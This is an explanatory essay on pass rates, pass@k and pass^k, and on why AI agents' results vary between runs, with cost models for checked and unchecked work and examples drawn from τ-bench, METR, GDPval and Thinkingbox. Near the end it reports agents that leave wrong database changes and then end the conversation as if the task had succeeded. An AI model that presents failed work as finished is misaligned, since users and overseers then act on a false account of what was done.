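# Reliability versus average success in AI benchmarks

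## What a pass rate averages over

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the finished work on each one is acceptable. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models, and companies quote the scores when they release a new model. The usual score is the share of attempts that succeed. Because that share is an average, it doesn't show how often a system will get a particular job right when it has to do it every day, which someone who wants to give it that job needs to know.

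Many current benchmarks test agents, which are AI models set up to act in several steps using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. Software around the model passes it instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent therefore tests the model and this software together. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The checker is the person, test or program that accepts or rejects the finished work. A good checker looks at results, so if an agent says it has booked a flight, the checker looks for the reservation in the airline's database.

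SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for programming agents, has 500 tasks, each a real problem report from a software project written in Python. The agent receives the code and the report, then edits the code. When it stops, a checker runs a set of tests. The run passes if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass. If the agent runs once on each task and 320 runs pass, its pass rate is 64%, which papers often write as pass@1.

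### Three agents that score 50%

An agent rarely has the same chance of success on every task. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that Codex, an early OpenAI model, solved 28.8% of 164 short Python problems with one attempt at each. The paper also gives the chance that a single attempt would succeed for three of the problems, and none of these chances matches the 28.8% average. Codex had a 90% chance of adding one to every number in a list, 17% of summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% of unscrambling a string whose letters had been rearranged within groups of three.

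The chance that a given agent succeeds on one particular task in one run is its task success probability for that task. Write p₁ for the probability on task 1, p₂ for task 2, and so on up to the last of N tasks. Then

pass rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

and a measured pass rate is an estimate of this mean. Very different sets of probabilities can have the same mean. Take three imaginary agents that all score 50%:

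- The all-or-nothing agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.
- The coin-flip agent has a 50% chance on every task.
- The mixed agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has even odds on the remaining third.

Two measures distinguish these agents. For a single task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged over tasks, and at k = 1 both equal the pass rate. If runs are independent, a task with success probability p contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k to pass@k and p^k to pass^k. Over eight runs, the coin-flip agent's pass^k is therefore 0.5^8, or 1 in 256. The mixed agent's is slightly above one third, almost all of it from the tasks it always solves.

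| Agent | Pass rate | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin-flip | 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Mixed | 50% | 33.5% | 66.5% |

These agents should be used differently. A user who can find out which half of the tasks the all-or-nothing agent solves can rely on it for those, but retrying the others wastes money. The coin-flip agent is too unreliable for unattended work, but with a dependable checker and eight tries at each task, it nearly always produces a correct solution.

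The all-or-nothing and coin-flip agents mark the upper and lower limits of pass^8 for a given pass rate. Since p^8 is never larger than p, pass^8 cannot exceed the pass rate, and it equals the pass rate only if every probability is 0 or 1. Because p^8 curves upward, any spread between tasks raises the average of p^8 for a fixed mean, so pass^8 is lowest when all tasks have equal odds. An agent with a 50% pass rate can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 0.4% to 50%. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which passes three runs in a row about 42% of the time. That figure is correct for a single task with 75% odds, but it is the minimum for a whole benchmark with a 75% pass rate.

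### Where the two measures came from

Pass@k comes from code generation. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turned pseudocode (a program sketched out in ordinary language) into working programs. Its success rate rose from 25.6% to 44.7% when it could compile up to 100 candidates per problem. Chen and colleagues used their measure to evaluate Codex in 2021. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each.

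The measure suits programming because automatic tests can pick out one good attempt among many bad ones. Without such tests, most of the gain disappears. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when tests chose among 100. It solved 44.5% when the researchers instead chose the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability.

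Other work allows no second attempt. If an agent wrongly cancels a customer's flight, it doesn't help the customer that seven other runs would have gone well. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure for this kind of work called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. The benchmark has an agent act as a customer-service representative for a shop or an airline, with a rulebook to follow and a database to change. GPT-4o, the best model tested, had a pass rate of about 61% on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

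That drop became the well-known result, but the 25% is also surprisingly high. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of passing each task on every attempt, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. So it must have passed a fair number of tasks almost every time and done poorly on others.

### What real agents look like

Agents tested since then also fall between the extremes. OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from August 2025, comes close to the mixed agent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, which tests AI agents, describes its results. METR sorts its tasks, mostly software work, by how long they take a human expert. It then uses an agent's results to estimate its time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate. GPT-5's horizon for 50% success was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours,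 GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

With more runs, some tasks in the "always solved" third may well show a failure. METR usually runs each task six times, and an agent with a 90% chance of passing a task would pass all six runs about 53% of the time. The "never solved" third may include broken tasks. In Anthropic's experience, a task that a leading model fails in every one of many runs is usually broken. For instance, its instructions might leave out a file location that the checker expects. This is a grading error, meaning that the answer key, instructions or test is wrong, so correct work can fail or incorrect work can pass.

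*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, ten for each task and agent configuration. An agent built on the open model Devstral-2 had a pass rate of 63.5%, a pass^5 (all five runs succeed) of 49.1% and a pass@5 (at least one of five succeeds) of 76.2%. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, its pass^5 would have been about 10% and its pass@5 about 99%. So it passed most tasks either almost always or almost never. A weaker agent, built on DeepSWE-preview, had a pass rate of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so requiring five successes in a row would cut its score by more than half.

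### Why two runs of the same task differ

A model's results can vary between runs even though its stored parameters and the task stay the same. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) sort this variation by where it enters.

The most familiar source of variation between runs is random sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random according to them. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which a support agent facing a refund request has a 64% chance of looking up the order, 20% of escalating the case, 14% of asking a question and 2% of refusing. Two runs can therefore differ from the first action. They then tend to remain different, because the agent's earlier words and the results of its earlier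 actions are part of the input to every later step.

The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero the software takes the most probable token, but runs can still differ. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one agent twice at temperature zero on a task from Django, a web framework, and the two runs matched for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one went on to "search" for the relevant class of code and the other to "check" the source. The run that searched a single file put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the run that looked through the whole directory found the right place and passed. Temperature zero also cut the pass rate of one DeepSWE-preview agent from 31.4% to 20.4%.

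The variation that remains at temperature zero comes mostly from rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add up a long list affects the last digits of the sum. This matters mainly when two tokens are almost equally likely. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer, while in another "have" was just ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran several models with sampling switched off on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (how many requests the machine handles together). For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. Higher numerical precision removed the variation on that set.

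People who use a model over the internet cannot keep these conditions constant. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the variation mainly to server load. As the number of requests from other customers changes, so does the batch size, which changes the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the variation to parallel calculations that finish in a varying order. Thinking Machines rejects that part of the explanation, arguing that the same calculation on the same batch gives exactly the same result every time. The disagreement matters little to users, because their results vary under either explanation.

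The agent's environment also varies, as web pages change and connections time out. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran the same model on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and changed only the computing resources. The score differed by 6 percentage points between the tightest and loosest resource limits. On one task, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-analysis software, and under a tight memory limit the run fails before the agent has written any of its solution. This is a difference between two test set-ups, not between two runs of one set-up, but a buyer whose machines differ from the tester's will still encounter it. The engineers also had the impression that pass rates vary with the time of day, but they did not measure this.

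In conversational tests, the user is another source of variation. In τ-bench, a second language model plays a customer with a fixed brief, such as returning a water bottle and exchanging a pet bed for the cheapest version, and writes new messages in each run. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1, and the database responds to a given action in the same way every time. So much of the inconsistency they measured probably began with small differences in what the customer wrote.

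An agent can be unpredictable on every task and still get a steady benchmark score, because luck on one task cancels luck on another. If an agent had a 50% chance of passing each of 500 tasks and tried each one once, its score would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 percentage points, so it would nearly always land between 45% and 55%. The scores of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points.

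### What a single average leaves open

A prospective user would first want to know whether a system that succeeds at a task once will succeed at it again. Pass^k measures this directly, but estimating it takes several runs of every task.

A model might also succeed every time on a benchmark's own wording but fail when a customer phrases the request differently. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and warns that the two may differ meaningfully. Running the same tasks more times would measure only accuracy on the benchmark's own questions.

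A pass rate also averages over task length, mixing short and long tasks in whatever proportion the benchmark's designers chose. An agent that scores 50% may finish nearly all the ten-minute tasks and almost none of the day-long ones, and it could score 80% or 20% on a different mix. METR's time horizon is an attempt to replace that one number with a curve that relates success to task length.

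## Deciding how reliable the system has to be

How reliable an agent must be depends on what its mistakes cost and on whether anyone catches them in time. The simplest case is work that goes straight into use with no check. Suppose that a success is worth G, an undetected failure costs L, and running the agent costs next to nothing. An agent with success probability p then earns pG − (1 − p)L per task on average, which is more than zero when

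p > L / (G + L)

This is the break-even reliability. If a success is worth $100, it rises with the loss as follows:

| Loss from an undetected failure | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|
| $100 | 50% |
| $900 | 90% |
| $9,900 | 99% |

The loss here is for a failure that nobody notices. The loss is usually much smaller when an agent stops and reports that it is stuck, though not every agent does this.

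The formula compares using the agent with leaving the task undone. If a person would otherwise do the task without error at a cost of H, the agent is worth using only if its failure probability is below H / (G + L). With a gain of $100, a loss of $900 and a person who charges $50, the agent needs 95% reliability instead of 90%.

Few people know exactly how much time a mistake will take to fix. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, therefore calculates how long fixing an error would have to take to cancel the savings. This "break-even defect cost" is the minutes saved per task divided by the extra errors per task that reach the user. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks still saves time overall if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. A user only has to judge whether a typical error takes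 more or less than ten hours.

In these formulas, p is the chance of success on one particular task, so a benchmark's pass rate is the wrong value for it. Take the mixed agent described earlier, which always solves a third of tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. If a success earns $100 and a failure costs $900, giving the agent every task loses an average of $400 per task. Giving it only the tasks it always solves earns $100 per task, but the user has to know which ones those are.

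### When the checker makes no mistakes

With a checker, a failed run no longer has to cause the loss L. If the checker accepts all correct work and rejects everything else, a failure wastes only the cost of the run and the check, and the agent can try again. The average number of runs needed for one success is 1/p, so

cost per success = (cost of a run + cost of a check) / p

If every run is checked and failed runs are repeated, an agent's reliability affects the price of the work but not its quality. At $2 per run and $3 per check, an agent that succeeds 50% of the time delivers correct work for $10 on average, and one that succeeds 10% of the time delivers it for $50. If a person would charge $80, both agents are worth using.

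*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio, without the cost of checking, to compare language models with one another and with human experts. If a user could choose the cheaper of a model and an expert for each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the paper estimates that a correct solution would cost an average of $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini and $14.01 with GPT-4o. The ratio becomes infinite when p is zero, as it is for a third of the mixed agent's tasks. More runs will never complete those tasks, so the user needs a limit on retries and someone to take over afterwards.

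Mathematics comes closest to having a perfect checker. In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open in quantum computing theory since 2008. According to Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found a complete proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks each logical step of a formal proof, accepted the main theorem. For someone who wants this theorem, it hardly matters how often the system fails on such problems, because a failed attempt would have used computing time and Lean would have rejected a proof with a gap.

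Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, hadn't yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it. He had reason to value the certificate, since a proof of the same conjecture that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced in 2019 had turned out to be wrong. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson had said their 19-page paper looked approachable and clear, though he hadn't studied it carefully.

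Even when Lean establishes that a proof supports its formal statement, a person still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the published conjecture. That is far less work than checking a whole proof. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) lists two more limits from the company's documentation: no machine checked the text of the paper, and one theorem relies on a result by other researchers that nobody has formalized.

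### What it costs when people do the checking

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean, so somebody has to review it. In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, experts needed on average 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt at it (Patwardhan et al., 2025). GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the experts, taking about four and a half minutes per task. Graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time.

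Most of the 90-fold advantage disappears once an expert has to review the work. If the expert reviews one attempt and does the task by hand when it isn't good enough, the process is only 1.12 times as fast as working unaided. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, it is 1.39 times as fast. The older GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, and using it slowed the expert down under both methods. With unlimited retries, the job took more than twice as long as doing it by hand.

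These figures imply a break-even reliability for checked work. Both methods save time when

p > (time for a run + time for a review) / time to do the task by hand

GPT-5's break-even win rate is about 28% (113.5 minutes divided by 404). OpenAI's o4-mini won 29.1% of the time, just above its break-even point, and saved the experts almost no time. An agent as fast as GPT-5 that won half the time would make the experts about 1.8 times as fast.

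Better models can't raise the speed indefinitely, because someone still has to review the work. Using GDPval's numbers, Lijo calculates that the process could never be more than 3.6 times as fast, even if GPT-5 never failed. The calculation favors the models by assuming that the reviewer catches every bad piece of work. It also puts them at a disadvantage, because it counts a success only when graders preferred the model's work to an expert's, and it leaves out that a professional would improve the instructions after a failed attempt and get faster at reviewing.

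Real reviewers also choose how carefully to look. Lijo models this with a reviewer who takes 5 minutes on average to find an error if there is one. An error takes 10 minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and wastes 600 minutes if it gets through, so finding it saves 590 minutes. Each minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding an error that is there, so starting to check saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. In this example, an agent needs to be about 99.15% reliable before its user should stop checking.

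Above that error rate, the best policy in the model is for the reviewer to keep checking until the chance that the draft still contains an error falls to 0.85%. That takes about 20 minutes if the agent is wrong half the time, and about 12 minutes if it is wrong 10% of the time. A better agent therefore saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, until it is good enough to use unchecked. Making the work easier to check does improve accuracy. If sources or automatic tests halve the time needed to find an error, they also roughly halve the chance that one remains after review.

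This assumes that reviewers know how often the agent is wrong. If the agent is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are will save about 12 minutes per draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall, after counting the time lost to extra errors. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer that checked short business briefs against company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. This isn't strong evidence about people, because the reviewer was an AI that had been given explicit costs. Lijo also cites an experiment in which management consultants used AI on a task that the model handled badly. They worked faster than consultants without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They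 may have trusted the model too much, or they may have seen little reason to check because the stakes were low.

### Checkers that let mistakes through

Suppose an automatic checker accepts all correct work and 10% of incorrect work. If an agent is right half the time, then out of 100 first attempts the checker accepts the 50 correct ones and 5 of the 50 wrong ones. The checker raises the share of correct work from 50% of all attempts to 90.9% of accepted ones. That is just above the 90% needed to break even on a task where an undetected mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good.

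It is tempting to send the 45 rejected tasks back for another try. If the agent has even odds on every task, this does no harm, because 9.1% of accepted work will be wrong on every round. With the mixed agent it goes badly. Its first attempts look the same, with 9.1% of accepted work wrong. But the rejected tasks are mostly ones it can never do, so on the second attempt a third of what the checker accepts is wrong. On the third it is 47%. If the agent retries until the checker accepts something, every impossible task eventually ends in accepted wrong work:

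| Attempts allowed | Tasks with correct work accepted | Tasks with wrong work accepted | Wrong share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 60.9% | 11.8% | 16.2% |
| 10 | 63.6% | 24.7% | 28.0% |
| No limit | 63.6% | 36.4% | 36.4% |

Allowing ten attempts instead of three adds fewer than three correct results per hundred tasks but about thirteen wrong ones. If a success is worth $100 and an accepted mistake costs $900, allowing one attempt earns an average of $5 per task, while allowing three loses about $45.

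*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in code written by AI models. The checker was the original tests for a set of short Python problems, and a much larger set of tests showed which accepted programs were actually correct. One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free. When the harm was large enough, it was best to make no attempts at all.

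Those models were from 2024 and earlier. Stronger agents can do more tasks, so the exact numbers won't carry over to current models. But the problem will remain as long as some tasks are beyond the agent and the checker can accept wrong answers.

The harm from retrying depends on how the checker fails. In the table, each wrong attempt has an independent 10% chance of being accepted. If the checker instead accepted anything on 10% of tasks and made no mistakes on the others, retrying would slightly lower the wrong share of the mixed agent's accepted work, from 9.1% to about 7%. The extra attempts would produce correct work on some tasks, and the checker would keep rejecting attempts at the impossible ones. Real test suites probably fall between these two cases. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong acceptances rose steeply with more attempts for one Llama model and much more gradually for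 others, and they couldn't explain the difference.

Checkers can also reject good work. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) warn in *Large Language Monkeys* that software tests, which are less thorough than proof checkers, can both accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench. The checker had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After the company fixed these problems and gave the agent a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95%.

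In daily use, a checker that rejects half of all correct work doubles the cost per success if it never accepts wrong work. If it also accepts 10% of wrong work, rejecting half of the correct work raises the wrong share of accepted first attempts from 9.1% to 16.7%. Anthropic advises using ordinary code as the checker where possible, and a language model where the job needs more flexibility. A language model checker should be able to answer "Unknown", and its verdicts should be regularly compared with those of human experts.

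### Harm done before the check

A check at the end helps only if nothing irreversible has happened by then. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem does no damage while it waits for review. An agent that sends an email or issues a refund has already acted. If each failed run does damage D, the cost per success with a perfect checker becomes

(cost of a run + cost of a check + (1 − p) × D) / p

If each failed run does $100 of damage, the 50% agent's price for correct work rises from $10 to $110. Retries can then make the agent more expensive than a person, however good the checker is. The usual remedy is to check the work before it takes effect, so the agent prepares the refund and a person or program approves it before any money moves. If an agent could do damage while it works, for instance by deleting files while looking for a fault, it can work on a copy.

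Rare disasters can account for most of the expected loss even when most failures are cheap. Suppose that 99% of undetected failures cost $100 and the remaining 1% cost $100,000. The average loss is then $1,099. If a success is worth $100, the system breaks even at about 92% reliability, compared with 50% if every failure cost $100. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their time and cost figures for GDPval leave out catastrophic mistakes. Expected value is also a poor guide for a business that a single bad failure could close, because the business would lose all later gains.

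### Whether 50% is a useful standard

METR's best-known time horizons are for 50% success, and many people find that bar too low to mean much. *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, a guide for developers of AI agents, says that a customer-support agent that fails every third request isn't ready for use. An agent that succeeds only half the time falls well short of that standard. In METR's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that take skilled people about 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter essay from May 2026, argues that such results won't by themselves persuade companies to hand over the work.

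A 50% success rate is usually too low for work that nobody checks. At that rate, an agent breaks even only if a failure loses no more than a success gains, and in customer service or accounting a failure usually loses a good deal more. When the work is checked, 50% can be more than enough. For the office tasks in GDPval, review took more than a quarter of the time needed to do the job, and an agent had to succeed 28% of the time to be worth using. In mathematics, where Lean does most of the checking, an agent that succeeded once in a hundred attempts could still be worth using. A 50% result is therefore useful to a programmer with thorough tests, but an airline can learn very little from it about whether to let an agent change bookings on its own.

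### Choosing between pass@k and pass^k

Which measure to use depends on the same distinction. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that have to succeed every time, such as customer-facing ones. For coding, it is often most interested in whether the agent succeeds on the first try, which the ordinary pass rate measures.

Pass@k is a realistic measure only if something can pick out the successful run. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) gives the example of a flight-rebooking agent that handles 70% of requests correctly. Its pass@3 is 97% and its pass^3 is 34%. The 97% would matter if the airline could recognize and cancel a wrong booking before it affected the customer, but otherwise the airline gets only one attempt per customer.

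Pass@k is also the right measure for dangerous abilities. Someone trying to break into a computer network needs to succeed only once, and will know when they have. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking in on each run, and the runs are independent, 20 runs give a 64% chance of at least one success. A safety tester who reported only the 5% would badly understate the danger. Pass@k overstates the danger if a failed attempt alerts the defenders, since the attacker may then get far fewer than 20 tries.

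Where every customer counts, pass^k needs to be read alongside the pass rate. At a 70% pass rate, about 300 of every 1,000 rebooking requests go wrong, whatever the pass^k. Pass^k shows whether the failures are concentrated on certain requests. A pass^3 close to 70%, instead of 34%, would mean the agent fails on the same requests each time, so the airline could learn to send those to its staff.

Once a company has decided which tasks to hand over, it needs to know that the agent can still do them after each change to the model or the software around it. Anthropic keeps separate test sets for this. One contains tasks the agent still struggles with, so its pass rate should start low. The other contains tasks the agent already handles, and its pass rate should stay close to 100%, so any drop is a warning. As the agent improves, tasks move from the first set to the second. A team can begin with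 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough for a small test to detect. A mature agent needs a larger set to detect smaller changes.

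## Running each task many times

To estimate pass^k or pass@k, the tester first picks the number of runs per task, n, which has to be at least k. Every run uses the same agent and starts from the same state, with no files or database changes left over from earlier runs. The tester then counts the successes on each task, c, and calculates

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

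C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The benchmark's score is the average of these values over all tasks.

The formulas work by counting sets of runs. Suppose an agent passes a task in 8 of 10 runs and the tester wants to estimate pass^8. There are 45 ways to pick eight runs from the ten, and only one leaves out both failures, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. The estimate for pass@k is 1 minus the share of sets of k runs that contain only failures. With two failures, every set of three runs contains a success, so the estimate for pass@3 is 100%.

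When k equals n, pass^k is the share of tasks the agent passed in every run, and pass@k is the share it passed at least once. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, uses this version with three runs per task. Its checker scores each run, and a run passes if it scores at least 0.75. Moving that threshold to 0.70 or 0.80 barely changes the models' ranking on pass^3 (the rank correlation with the original order is at least 0.89). With a threshold of 0.90, the correlation drops to 0.74. A tester who gives partial credit should therefore decide what counts as a success before looking at the results.

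### Why the simple formula comes out too high

*Pass@k vs Pass^k* gives a shorter formula for pass^k, (c/n)^k. This is a plug-in estimate, meaning it uses the observed success rate as the task's true success probability. For 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 8, it gives 0.8^8, or 16.8%, more than seven times the 2.2% from counting sets.

To see which to trust, suppose the agent's true success probability on the task is 80%. The true pass^8 is then 16.8%, so the plug-in estimate is exactly right after 8 successes. But ten runs produce exactly 8 successes only 30% of the time, and the other outcomes matter too:

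| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Estimate from counting sets | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| Average over all outcomes | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

Counting sets gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average. The plug-in estimate is 12 percentage points too high on average, because one success too many raises it from 16.8% to 43.0%, while one too few lowers it only to 5.8%. For pass@k, plugging in the observed rate gives a figure that is too low on average.

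For a single task, the unbiased estimate is still very noisy. In this example it is 0% about a third of the time and 100% about a tenth of the time. The 45 sets contain less evidence than their number suggests, because any two of them share at least six runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the exact variance from this overlap. If p is the task success probability, then

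variance = Σ w_r × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)), summed over r from 1 to k

where w_r = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k) is the chance that two randomly chosen sets have r runs in common. In the example, the standard deviation comes to 30 percentage points, nearly twice the true value of 16.8%. Twenty runs instead of ten would reduce it to about 18 points.

Averaging over many tasks removes most of this noise. With 100 tasks like the one in the example, the unbiased average would have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The plug-in average would vary about as much, but around 28.7% instead of 16.8%. Adding tasks would not correct this bias, but running each task more times would, because the observed success rates would be closer to the true ones.

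### Two shortcuts that give wrong answers

Pass^k is calculated by raising each task's pass rate to the power k and then averaging the results. Raising the benchmark's overall pass rate to the power k is a shortcut that gives only the lowest pass^k the agent could have. Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an overall pass rate of 35%. Raising 35% to the fifth power gives 0.5%, but the correct pass^5 is 0.75 × 0.2^5 + 0.25 × 0.8^5, or 8.2%, nearly all of it from the easier quarter of the tasks.

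Another mistake is to count each automatic test in a programming task as a separate run. A program that passes four of ten tests is then treated like an agent that succeeded in four of ten runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives an example with two made-up agents, one that submits a program passing 4 of 10 tests and another that submits one passing 2 of 5. With these numbers, the pass@k formula gives the first agent a pass@5 of 97.6% and the second 100%, even though both passed 40% of their tests. On a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, where a run has to pass all its tests, each agent would have one failed run.

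### From τ-bench to Thinkingbox

The unbiased formula for pass^k comes from Yao and colleagues. On their 115 shop tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was about 61% for a single run and under 25% for succeeding on all eight runs. On the 50 airline tasks, which had more complicated rules, its pass rate was about 35%.

Repeated runs also helped them find faulty tasks. They wrote each brief for the simulated customer so that only one final state of the database could be right, then ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those with low or zero success rates. Otherwise, failures caused by an ambiguous brief would have looked like unreliability in the agent. The scores are now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4o is a 2024 model.

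Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of the same kind that includes recent models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, they ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. The benchmark, Thinkingbox, covers a shop, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a digital bank and a consulting firm. All five companies are fictional, but the tasks follow patterns in confidential records of real support cases.

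In each run, the agent talks to a customer or employee played by another language model, GPT-5.4-mini. The agent must follow a company policy of up to 3,700 words and make the right changes in the company's database. A checker then compares the final database with the correct one and fails the run if anything is wrong, missing or extra. The database resets before every run.

In one task, a bank employee who can read an internal admin panel asks for permission to make changes in it. The bank's policy requires the agent to treat a change of access level as a new access request. In the run that Li and colleagues describe, the agent looked up the policy, confirmed the employee's role, and then tried to grant the access directly. The tool returned an error because the employee already had access to the panel, and the agent never recovered.

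The results for five of the models were:

| Model | Pass rate | pass@20 | Published pass^20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 (25.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 (13.4%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.28% | 84.81% | 11.75% | 44 (8.7%) |

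GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same pass rate, but Kimi-K3 is much less consistent. Astra passed 231 tasks every time, failed 147 every time, and had mixed results on only 129. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408. A company with a dependable checker and cheap retries would get more work out of Kimi-K3, because it passed all but 31 tasks at least once. Astra would be the better choice if the company can't check the work but can find out which tasks Astra always gets right.

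GPT-5.4's pass rate was seven points higher than Astra's, but it passed all 20 runs on 103 fewer tasks, so choosing between them by pass rate alone would be a mistake. Raising the overall pass rate to the twentieth power can also badly underestimate the share of tasks a model passes 20 out of 20 times. For Astra, whose pass rate was 58.31%, this gives about 1 in 48,000, but Astra passed all 20 runs on nearly half of the tasks.

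The published pass^20 figures need some care because Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimate. With 20 runs per task, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks passed in every run, which for GPT-5.2 is 44 out of 507, or 8.7%. The plug-in estimate also gives partial credit for tasks passed in only some runs. For example, a task that GPT-5.2 passed in 19 of 20 runs counts as 0.95^20, or 36% of a task. This partial credit raises its pass^20 to 11.75%, about a third higher than the unbiased estimate.

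Li and colleagues chose the plug-in estimate because the unbiased one is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes it hard to tell weak models apart on difficult tasks. That is a fair reason when the aim is to rank models, but the last column of the table is more useful for judging how often an agent gets through 20 runs without a mistake. Claude Opus 5's published figure seems to come from that column already, since 47.53% is 241 out of 507. If so, its lead over Astra is about two points, rather than the 0.6-point difference between the published figures.

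### Failures that look like finished work

Many of the failed runs would have been hard for a user to spot. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had made at least one call to a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally. In 43%, the database contained an unwanted change. Most of these failures are the more damaging kind, in which the agent doesn't report that it is stuck.

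The most common problem was an error that the agent didn't recover from, such as a failed lookup or a tool that rejected a request. These errors accounted for 80% of a model's failures on average, and 97% of Astra's. These shares may overstate how often tool errors were the cause, because the researchers gave each failure only one label and checked for tool errors first. A run with both a tool error and a wrong update counted as a tool error.

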